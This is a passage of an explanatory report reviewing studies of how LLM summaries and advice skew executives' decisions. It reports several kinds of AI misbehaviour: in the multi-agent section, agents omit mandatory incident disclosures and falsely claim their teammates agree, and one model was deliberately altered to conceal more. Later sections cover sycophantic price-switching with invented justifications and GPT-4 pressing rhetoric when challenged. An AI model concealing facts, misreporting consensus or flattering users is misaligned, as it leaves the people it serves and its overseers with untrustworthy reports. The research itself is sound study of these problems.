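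Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 remedies, 15 of which applied to summaries, on every model except GPT-3.5-turbo. All 15 reduced tone changes in Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews, and the best cut the rate from 34.5% to 22.5%. Elsewhere, no remedy cut the rate by more than 1.3 percentage points, and most raised it. A prompt telling the model to avoid bias, cover the whole text and preserve its tone was the most useful remedy for news and among the least demanding to run. It lowered the rate on interviews by about one point in all three models, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%. Making negative words less likely as the model wrote gave Llama-3-8B its best result on reviews, 13.6%, but a tool that keeps its tone steady by suppressing negative words is a poor choice for an executive.

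Only one of the 90 combinations of remedy, model and material lowered the primacy score. Even a method that gave each third of the source an equal share of the summary raised the score, from 7.0% to 15.1% for Llama-3-8B on reviews. This odd result casts some doubt on the score.

The other three remedies were for checking news stories rather than summarising them. The most effective was prompting the model to state its confidence. On stories published after the models were trained, this raised Phi-3-mini's score from 8% to 29%, counting only items it judged correctly in both a true and a falsified version. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, from 15% to 23%, but Llama-3-8B fell from 21% to 19%.

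### How much of the change is classifier error

When GPT-4o-mini mislabels a text, it can register a change of tone that never happened. Suppose a summariser preserves tone perfectly. The classifier is right with probability $a$, its errors on the original and the summary are independent, and it divides them evenly between the two wrong labels. The labels match if both are right or both are wrong in the same way, so the rate of false changes is

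$$1-a^2-\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

A classifier that is right 90% of the time would therefore report changes in 18.5% of cases even if nothing had changed. In their appendix, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. At that accuracy, the rate of false changes would be 15.0%. GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models scored between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews, about what a perfect summariser would score under these assumptions.

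The same assumptions give a rough correction. At 92% accuracy, a real change would register about 92.5% of the time, so if $c$ is the true rate of change, the measured rate is

$$0.150\,(1-c)+0.925\,c$$

A measured rate of 21.86% then implies a true rate of about 9%, and Phi-3-mini's 34.5% on reviews implies about 25%.

This correction is probably too large. A summary repeats much of the original, so a classifier that misreads one will often misread the other in the same way, and a shared mistake doesn't count as a change. Star ratings are also an imperfect standard, since some customers write lukewarm reviews and give five stars. On the other hand, the accuracy test covered only reviews, and three of the four models had higher rates on interviews. If the classifier was 88% accurate on interviews, its errors alone could produce the 22% measured for the Llama models. The true average for these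 models is probably between 9% and 22%.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Tone is also only one part of framing. A summary could move the lawsuit to the last line, or compare profit with last year's figure instead of the plan, without changing its tone.

### Findings that become broader

The Iraq dossier's main fault was omitting the warnings about thin evidence, which a tone classifier might not have detected. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for a similar fault in research summaries. They counted three kinds of broadening, all of which could also occur in the acquisition brief. "Most of the 400 customers surveyed planned to renew" could become a claim about customers in general. "Customers were satisfied" could become "customers are satisfied". Either statement could also become advice, such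 as "the company should raise its prices".

They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and the rest on 100 full medical articles. The table shows how often the newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
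|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking a model to be accurate mostly backfired. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change that setting. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they drew broad conclusions, but this is only mildly reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its rate was twice that of the abstracts.

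Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLM summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts', with a margin of error from 3.1 to 7.7. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds rise faster than percentages. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that 68% of the LLM summaries did.

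These experts set a high standard for comparison because they had no deal to promote. A head of acquisitions summarising the same kind of evidence might well do worse than they did, and perhaps worse than the LLMs.

The measure is also strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would consider harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Turning a finding into advice matters more to an executive, but it was uncommon. Given a plain request, the four older models did this in 1.5% to 3% of abstracts.

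### Whether minority views survive

A summary of many people's opinions can describe the majority accurately and still omit the one group that has noticed a problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it and how detailed, neutral and fit for policy use the summary was.

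The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge and applied it to 18 models. The models consistently represented minority positions less well than majority ones. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings, though this was higher than the roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM. The result is therefore better evidence that a bias exists than of its size.

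Asking a model for balance does little to make its summaries fairer. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, had five models summarise sets of political tweets or product reviews in which the two sides were equal or split three to one, then checked whether the summaries kept those proportions. On one measure, where lower is fairer, the models scored between 55 and 58 with a plain prompt. Adding "be fair with your output" moved the scores by about two points at most, sometimes upwards. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step and count the opinions on each side before writing lowered its score from 54.7 with the plain prompt to 51.4.

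A proportional summary may be the wrong goal for an executive. If 290 employees of the target are content and ten engineers say its main product is unsafe, such a summary would give the engineers about 3% of the space, even though the chief executive needs to hear their warning first.

### Two British government tools

British government departments have tested AI on public consultations, in which thousands of people comment on a proposed policy. Officials traditionally read a sample of the responses, list its themes and mark which themes appear in each response. A minister is likely to see the most common themes and some quotations.

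Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator is a government team that also built the tool, Consult. An AI model proposes themes, officials approve them, and an LLM assigns them to responses. In the trial, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. The evaluation scored agreement by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall $R$, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found:

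$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reviewer marks themes A and C and Consult marks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) had earlier found in *Consult Evaluation* that the tool was generally good at assigning themes to responses in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. It scored 0.76 on that consultation, and 0.79 and 0.82 on a call for views about the water industry, according to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

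The comparison in the benefits trial favors the tool, because reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed only the ones they disagreed with. When two people separately edit the same draft, each version usually ends up closer to the draft than to the other version. If each reviewer leaves the labels on 80% of the responses unchanged and they never make the same change, each matches the tool 80% of the time, but they match each other only 64% of the time. This design therefore makes it almost certain that the tool will score above the human baseline.

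The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test, in which neither the humans nor the AI saw the other's work. The tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found, and its F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75. On live consultations, where officials started from the tool's output, the figures were 90% and 0.93. The two tests used different consultations, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. Still, officials who check a machine's draft may accept things they would not have written themselves. A chief executive whose staff have reviewed an AI brief could ask whether any of them read the source material first.

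Consult's errors were mostly omissions. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, which the Incubator attributes to the reviewers being more inclusive. The omissions moved the main themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. But that check excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses, it could have left out a point that 249 people made.

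People who sort responses by hand can miss rare views too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of respondents hold a view, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. The transport tool processes every response and lists rare themes separately, which is a sensible way to keep them from being lost. The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the time and cost of a medium-sized consultation. All these trials measured how officials and software sort comments, and none examined how the results affected ministers' decisions.

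### Whether newer models do better

No one appears to have published a repeat of the tone test or the overgeneralisation test on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the rates have fallen. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most of its contemporaries. That is a reason not to assume steady improvement, but it is weak evidence about models released a year later.

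The 2026 research covers related questions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the claim that LLMs have solved summarisation. Some of the evidence for that claim comes from LLM judges, which can favour their own output, and some comes from counts of unsupported statements, which penalise human writers for deliberately adding context. In *SciZoom* (2026), a test on scientific papers, summaries were close to the reference texts in meaning but shared much less of their exact wording. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, did no better than the best models about a hundredth of its size. Rewording is often harmless, but caveats depend on exact wording more than most sentences do.

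*Attention Flows* (2026) tested current models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 150 novels. The models' summaries shared little wording with Wikipedia's and differed from them in sentence structure. The paper also matched the summaries to the passages they came from, a method that could show which parts of an executive's file a brief leaves out. Novels are a poor guide to how often this happens in briefs, however, because missing a subplot doesn't put a company at risk.

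### When several agents write the brief

A growing number of systems divide work among several AI agents, models that carry out tasks and exchange messages. One agent may search, another summarise and a third edit. In *Nothing to Declare*, Chidichimo and Wallis (2026) tested whether agents pass on unwelcome facts. In their main experiment, they altered the internals of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to make it conceal more, but they also recorded how the unaltered model behaved.

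In each of five scenarios, an agent had a duty to report an incident, such as a skipped aircraft inspection. Its instructions stated that disclosure was mandatory even though the immediate problem was over, and that disclosing would cancel a bonus or put funding at risk. The agent chose "disclose" or "omit" and could revise its choice in three later rounds. It worked alone, in a team with four silent members who always voted to disclose, or in a team of five active agents. The table gives omission rates for the unaltered model. The first two columns show how often one agent chose to omit in the later rounds, and the last shows how often at least three of five active agents did so in their final vote.

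| Incident | Alone | In a silent team | Majority of an active team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed customer records | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Serious reaction in a drug trial | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| Pathogen at a food plant | 2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Skipped aircraft inspection | 3% | 8% | 0.5% |
| False statistic in a news story | 31% | 29% | 4.5% |

Being on a team made omission more common in four of the five scenarios, though only slightly in the drug trial. When the agent couldn't see its own earlier messages, omission rates were 8.5% to 39% in silent teams and 0.7% to 28% alone. The team setting combined shared stakes, an audience and a vote, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. In 3% to 7% of the unaltered model's team responses, the agent also claimed without basis that its teammates agreed.

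Active teams look much safer partly because a majority of agents is less likely to omit something than a single agent is. If five agents each omitted the false statistic 29% of the time, independently, a majority would omit it in about 15% of cases. Teams whose members couldn't see each other's messages came close, at 12.5%. When members could see them, the rate fell to 4.5%, so discussion seems to have helped in that scenario. In the other four scenarios, sharing messages changed the unaltered teams' rates by three points at most.

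Results from one small model on five invented incidents can't establish how often the systems that executives use omit facts. The agents also faced an explicit choice to disclose or omit, whereas an agent writing a brief can drop a fact without making that choice.

How the agents are arranged may matter as much as how often each one omits something. Suppose each agent omits an unwelcome fact 8% of the time, independently of the others. If five agents decide by majority vote, the fact is lost in about 0.5% of cases. If three agents search, summarise and edit in sequence, each seeing only what the previous one passed on, it is lost in 22%.

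## How AI narrows the options and echoes the executive's own view

An AI tool can steer an executive before she has weighed any evidence. If it draws up the list of options, she is unlikely to choose one that isn't on it. If it fits its answer to the way she phrased the question, she may get her own opinion back with better arguments. Human staff do both too, so it is hard to say how much AI adds to these effects.

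### More options but less strategy

In *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, Kim, Lin and Wu (2024), researchers at the business school INSEAD, tested how AI affects the options people consider. They ran a randomised trial with 305 MBA students and registered the design in advance. Each student read a short case about a company with falling profits, explained the causes, listed every strategic option available and picked the best. One group worked without AI, a second could use an LLM only to develop options, and a third could also use it to identify the causes.

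*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, the working paper on the results, reports that students with an LLM generated more alternatives. But students who also used it to diagnose the company's problems produced a less strategic set of options, which didn't happen when the LLM helped only with the later steps. The registered plan had two people who didn't know a student's group label each option as strategic or operational. Leaving a market would presumably count as strategic, and renegotiating a supply contract as operational.

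A longer list can therefore be worse, especially for somebody who sees only part of it. Suppose one analyst lists five options, three of them strategic, and another lists eight with an LLM's help, also including three strategic ones. If an assistant picks three options at random to show the chief executive, the first list always supplies at least one strategic option, but there is an 18% chance that the second supplies none.

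The researchers suggest that the LLM's diagnosis anchors everything that follows. A student who reads that costs are the problem will look for ways to cut costs, and may never ask whether the company is in the wrong business. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately. Other ready-made diagnoses might have the same effect. *Frameworks and strategic decision-making* (Kim and Wu, 2026) registers a trial on how using frameworks affects the options people come up with.

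The participants were MBA students rather than executives, and the trial was planned for February 2024, with models that are now old. Still, the finding suggests that, as an easy precaution, the chief executive's staff could write down what they think the problem is before they ask an LLM for solutions.

### What models recommend by default

A model may favour some strategies before it knows much about the company. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) describes a test of seven leading models. Each model had to make seven choices between opposed strategies, and it made each choice 50 times.

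The answers of nearly all the models favored making a distinctive product over competing on cost, using technology to help workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term performance. Asking a second model would therefore seldom have produced different advice, since the answers differed much only on whether to explore new markets or get more out of the existing business.

The researchers then tried to shift these preferences in more than 15,000 ChatGPT trials using GPT-5. They reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, demanded pros and cons, and promised it a reward. These prompts changed the share of default answers by less than 2% on distinctive products and on helping workers. On the other five choices, they moved the answers by about 22%, sometimes further towards the default. Most of that shift came from reversing the order of the options, which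 made the default answer 19% less likely. The order has no bearing on which strategy is better, so the shift isn't evidence of more careful reasoning.

Describing the company helped only a little. In another 15,000 trials, the researchers varied the industry and the amount of detail, and the answers moved by 11% on average, again in both directions.

The researchers treat an even split between the options as neutral, which is debatable. Few companies can be the cheapest in their market, so an adviser who knows nothing else might sensibly recommend a distinctive product. That advice might also be right for both a bank and a technology start-up. A more informative test would be to describe a company whose circumstances clearly favour competing on cost and see whether the model's advice changes.

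Even a sensible default gives the executive little information, however. Suppose a distinctive product is the right strategy for half of all companies, and a model recommends it to 95% of those companies and to 90% of the others. When the chief executive receives this recommendation, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 51\%$$

An executive learns almost nothing when a model gives its default recommendation, even if the advice comes with three pages about her company. If the model instead recommends competing on cost, the chance that it is right is 67%, so advice that goes against a model's default deserves more attention.

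Romasanta and colleagues attribute these preferences to the training text, in which fashionable ideas appear often and are described favorably. *Mean Articulation Machines* likewise argues that LLMs' strengths and weaknesses come from their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but the trials measured the preferences without testing their cause.

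When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended both strategies at once. Romasanta and colleagues warn that this can leave a company without the focus to do either well. They advise leaders to use LLMs to expand the list of options but to make the choice themselves. The INSEAD trial suggests that leaders should also make the diagnosis themselves.

### An option nobody should choose

An extra option can change a decision even if it is plainly worse than one already on the list. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025).

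Participants chose between a $59 online magazine subscription and a $125 subscription to both the print and online editions. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which nobody should want because the same money buys both editions. Some participants had no AI, while one group had to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering.

Without AI, adding the print-only subscription cut the share of people choosing the cheap one from about 78% to 68%. Among those who had to consult the assistant, the share fell from about 85% to 55%, so the useless option had roughly three times the effect. BIT's user testing suggests this happened because the assistant's advice could change when the third option was added. With two options, it could warn that the expensive one was there to distort the user's judgement, and this warning favoured the cheap one. With three,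 it could correctly identify the print-only subscription as a decoy, but then call the $125 bundle the most logical choice because it was better than the decoy.

An intermediary could do this to the chief executive by accident. Suppose she can license the target's technology for $20 million or buy the whole company for $100 million. An analyst adds a third option, buying only the factories for $100 million. An AI tool asked to compare the three may report that buying the company is clearly better than buying the factories. This is true, but it has no bearing on whether she should license the technology.

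The same assistant made people more rational in other scenarios. In one, participants tended to keep a room they had paid for when a better one became free. Paying $300 up front rather than $30 raised the share who kept it by 29 percentage points without AI, but by only 16 points among those who had to consult the assistant. The results are less certain than the sample size suggests, because 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use it. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this difference could greatly shrink or reverse some of the effects.

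### "Why should we buy?" and "Should we buy?"

The wording of a question can restrict both the options and the evidence in the answer. In the earlier acquisition example, the file has five findings in favour of the purchase and five against, and the chief executive initially puts the chance that the company is good at 40%. This time the answer can include up to eight findings. The table shows how an LLM might respond to her questions, and what her estimate would become if she took the findings as a fair sample.

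| Question | Options covered | Findings for and against | Her estimate | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why should we buy?" | Pay in cash, in shares or in stages | 5 and 0 | 96% | Buy |
| "Should we buy?", asked next in the same conversation | Buy or don't buy | 5 and 3 | 73% | Buy |
| "Should we buy?", asked in a new conversation | Buy or don't buy | 4 and 4 | 40% | Don't buy |

The first question assumes the purchase, so the only options left are ways of paying for it. An LLM that lists the five reasons to buy has done what the chief executive asked. But if somebody forwards the answer to the board without the question, even a wary director wouldn't know that she had asked only for reasons to buy.

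The second question is neutral, but the first is still in the model's input and makes her wishes easy to guess. The model's answer is the same as it would be in a new conversation, except that one favourable finding replaces an unfavourable one. That swap multiplies the odds by four. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy in much the same way, as a problem of which evidence the user gets to sample.

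Even in the new conversation, the AI doesn't mention taking a minority stake or waiting until the lawsuit ends, because "should we buy?" is a yes-or-no question. To find those options, she would have to ask what the company could do instead of buying.

### What a suggested price does

Executives often reveal what they think by mentioning a number. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef measured how much a number in the prompt changes the price a model recommends. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as pricing strategists and set a launch price for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. With no suggested price in the prompt, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58.

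Cohen and Hage-Youssef then collected more than 350,000 recommendations while varying four things. They changed the suggested price, its source (from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey), the completeness of the product information, and whether the suggestion came before or after the model's first answer. When it came first, its pull can be written as

$$\text{pull}=\frac{\text{price with the suggestion}-\text{price without it}}{\text{suggested price}-\text{price without it}}$$

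A pull of 0% means the suggestion did not move the model's answer, and 100% means the answer moved all the way to the suggested price. The table gives the pull calculated from the averages across all sources. It also shows how often each model switched to exactly the suggested price when the suggestion came after the model had answered, in a message beginning "Are you sure".

| Suggested price | Claude, pull | GPT, pull | Claude, switched after one challenge | GPT, switched after one challenge |
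|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% below its usual price | 13% | 27% | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| 20% below | 46% | 45% | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| 20% above | 45% | 88% | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| 55% above | 15% | 54% | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 | 5% | 12% | 12.6% | 0.0% |

It can be sensible to move partway towards a colleague's figure, because the colleague may know something. When the suggestion came first, both models gave less weight to extreme prices, and Claude gave more weight to better sources. When the suggested price was 20% above Claude's own, Claude moved its price by about $8 if the suggestion came from McKinsey and $5 if it came from an intern.

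But the suggestion contained the same information whether it came before or after Claude's first answer, so evidence can't easily explain why Claude adopted it much more often when it came after. The source also made far less difference then. After a single challenge, Claude adopted the price 20% above its own in 95% of cases when an intern had suggested it.

Repeated pressure made this worse. After up to five challenges, Claude had accepted $160 in 83% of conversations, though that price was well into the luxury range given in the product information, while GPT never accepted it. Neither model accepted $1,000, and Claude accepted $10, less than the shirt cost to make, in only 13% of conversations.

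Claude also changed the reasons it gave. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive price for a new brand's shirt. After being told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and argued that the shirt belonged among luxury products. A chief executive who saw only the last answer would think she had an independent analysis that happened to agree with the intern.

Both models in the table are small versions of their makers' products, and the study covers only one product, a T-shirt. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly responded to suggested prices, but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) tested four larger models on business scenarios and gave them flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged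 the flawed assumptions and others tended to comply, so an executive can't assume her tool behaves like either of those two in the table.

### Whether sycophancy changes decisions

A sycophantic answer does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 1,510 American adults. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to give a stranger. For each task, they stated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked with an AI chatbot for up to four minutes. In some conversations, hidden instructions made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual.

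The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered people in all 30 tasks. If this pushed people further the way they were leaning, it would widen the gap between those who leaned towards a high answer and those who leaned towards a low one:

$$\text{polarisation}=\bar{y}_{\text{leaning high}}-\bar{y}_{\text{leaning low}}$$

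Instead, a conversation with the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 measured without AI. The estimated effect was a reduction in 25 of the 30 tasks. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

One of their explanations is that people who lean one way have often neglected the reasons on the other side. The acquisition example shows how this could work. If all eight findings are new to a chief executive, an answer with five in favour and three against raises her confidence in the deal from 40% to 73%. If she already knew the five favourable ones, her confidence was 96% before she asked, and the same answer lowers it to 73% because only the three unfavourable findings are new. A biased answer can therefore correct someone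 who already knows her own side of the argument, but it gives less protection to a leader who wants a deal before she knows much about the company.

In the more sycophantic version of the chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the chatbot no longer narrowed the gap significantly. This version made people surer of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did, although it seemed to improve their accuracy less. They also rated it less useful and less enjoyable.

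An earlier study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), seems to conflict with this result, but both can be true. In its two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 people, sycophantic replies changed how participants judged the situation and what they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared a deliberately sycophantic AI with one that pushed back, so it doesn't show whether talking to an ordinary chatbot is worse than not talking to one.

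How far these findings apply to executives is uncertain. The participants were members of the public who had formed their leanings minutes earlier, usually with a few dollars at stake. A chief executive who has championed a merger for a year has more to defend and might keep asking until she gets the answer she wants, which the pricing study suggests some models would eventually give.

### Whether human staff are any better

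Human staff also propose familiar options and flatter their superiors. Consultants recommend the strategy that worked for their last client, and when leaders punish unwelcome conclusions, intelligence analysts have reason to hold them back. If models learned from human writing to favor fashionable strategies, people who read the same material probably favor them too.

The experiments described so far can't show whether advice from AI is worse than advice from colleagues. The INSEAD trial and the studies by BIT and by Conlon and Schwardmann compare people who use AI with people who decide without it, but not with people who get advice from colleagues. Romasanta and colleagues tested only models, as did Cohen and Hage-Youssef. The *Harvard Business Review* article likens LLMs to junior consultants, but the test didn't include any junior consultants.

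Two other papers do compare models with human experts, though not on flattery. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* used an accelerator programme and a start-up competition, and found that LLMs could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran two studies comparing how LLMs and human experts ranked business models, with 60 business models in each. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts' rankings. That supports asking several times before trusting a ranking, though the experts could be wrong too.

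Flattery is usually easier to notice from a person than from an LLM. If the head of acquisitions drops his objections as soon as the chief executive frowns, she sees him do it and may remember it next time. An LLM can change its answer just as quickly in a conversation with her assistant, but the page that reaches her will contain only the final answer and its reasons.

An executive who has told an LLM what she wants can start a new conversation and leave that out, but she can't make her head of acquisitions forget it. A new conversation won't remove any tendency the model has to favor certain options regardless of how she asks.

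## Experiments in which managers and officials decide with AI analysis

Several experiments have tested whether seeing AI analysis changes the decisions of managers, consultants and officials, since a skewed answer does no harm if the executive ignores it. In most of these experiments, nobody told the AI to favour an outcome. In the others, researchers planted wrong answers to see who would catch them.

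### Predicting winners

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the chip-maker Nvidia's share price one month ahead. The researchers then split them at random, according to Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025). Some discussed Nvidia with their peers in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

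The two groups started with similar expectations. Executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. The article's published summary reports the direction of these changes but not their size.

The change in optimism is the more solid result, because participants were randomly assigned to consult ChatGPT or not. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because every forecast was judged against Nvidia's share price on a single day. If the price had risen sharply that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate.

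Suppose a share rises by 1% in an average month, with a standard deviation of 15%. One group forecasts a rise of 2% and the other a rise of 8%. The second group is too optimistic, but it will still be closer to the truth whenever the share rises by more than 5%, which happens in about 39% of months. Recruiting 3,000 executives instead of 300 wouldn't help, since the same price would decide which group won. If $x$ is the actual percentage change, the cautious group's advantage in squared error is

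$$(8-x)^2-(2-x)^2=60-12x$$

The advantage averages 48, with a standard deviation of 180. Researchers would need about 56 unrelated forecasts, from different months or different shares, for the average to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) provide some broader evidence in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, although they tested models without executives. Individual shares tend to reverse direction over short periods, but the models forecast that recent trends would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. Rewording the prompt only modestly reduced the models' reliance on past returns when ranking shares, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. Executives who ask a model about a rising share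 may therefore get an overly optimistic answer, which is consistent with the Nvidia experiment.

The experiment had no group that reconsidered alone, so it can't show how much either group would have changed its judgments without ChatGPT or discussion. It also can't separate the harm of consulting ChatGPT from the benefit of talking to colleagues. The comparison is still useful to an executive choosing between the two before a meeting.

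*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, a study in the journal *Strategy Science*, found no such harm. Its 348 participants had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy, and 243 described themselves as managers or top-level employees. They watched pitch videos from two start-ups that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of each as an investor would, and picked the one they expected to do better. The start-up that made a water-filter bottle had succeeded, while the one that made a charging and storage device for power sockets had failed.

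The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and with either unlimited time or three minutes per start-up. The table shows how many picked the water bottle.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per start-up | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the two rows gives 65% with the chatbot and 58% without it, a gap of about 8 points with a margin of error of about 10. The true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 18 points. The study also depends on a single outcome, so a chatbot that happened to favour water bottles would have appeared to improve people's foresight. The researchers excluded 13 people who had the chatbot but didn't use it, and these may have been the people most sceptical of AI.

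The chatbot did change how people described the problem. Their lists of pros and cons covered more categories, such as costs or market size, but gave less detail on each and were less like the average participant's list. Some of this may be an artefact, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons under the same criteria they used to score the lists. Anyone who copied its answer would have seemed to think more broadly. Participants with the chatbot also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their analysis. A chief executive who receives a wide-ranging list of pros and cons therefore can't assume that the sender has thought about every item.

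### A verdict with and without reasons

Executives often ask for the reasoning behind a recommendation so that they can check it. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasoning affects evaluators' judgements, in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for innovations with a social purpose. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners judged 48 proposals for improving access to health. Some worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's verdict of pass or fail, and some saw the verdict with a written rationale.

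Screeners with either form of AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it, though nobody intended to make the screening harsher. The screeners without AI judged the proposals themselves, so they provide something close to a full-source benchmark for measuring how far GPT-4 steered the others toward rejection.

The rationale made people more likely to follow the verdict, particularly on subjective criteria such as quality. In a later paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that both AI groups screened better than people working alone, but those who saw a rationale did no better than those who saw only the verdict.

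Suppose the rationale led screeners to accept 100 verdicts that they would otherwise have rejected. If accuracy stayed the same, about 50 of those switches corrected a mistake and about 50 created one, since the only choices are pass and fail. GPT-4 would then have been right in only about half of these disputed cases, even though its verdicts were useful overall, and its reasons would not have helped screeners tell when it was right.

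Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed the LLM's rationale more when it was persuasive and consistent across criteria. They think screeners used its coherence as a shortcut for judging whether it was right, but an LLM can write as coherently about a bad proposal as about a good one. They also found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. Early-stage proposals have no established correct answers, so any measure of accuracy depends partly on other people's judgement. The screeners also had much less at stake than a chief executive choosing where to invest.

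Executives who challenge an AI's rationale may only get more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, possibly because only some of them challenged the model. When challenged, GPT-4 produced more forceful arguments instead of reconsidering its answer, appealing to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested.

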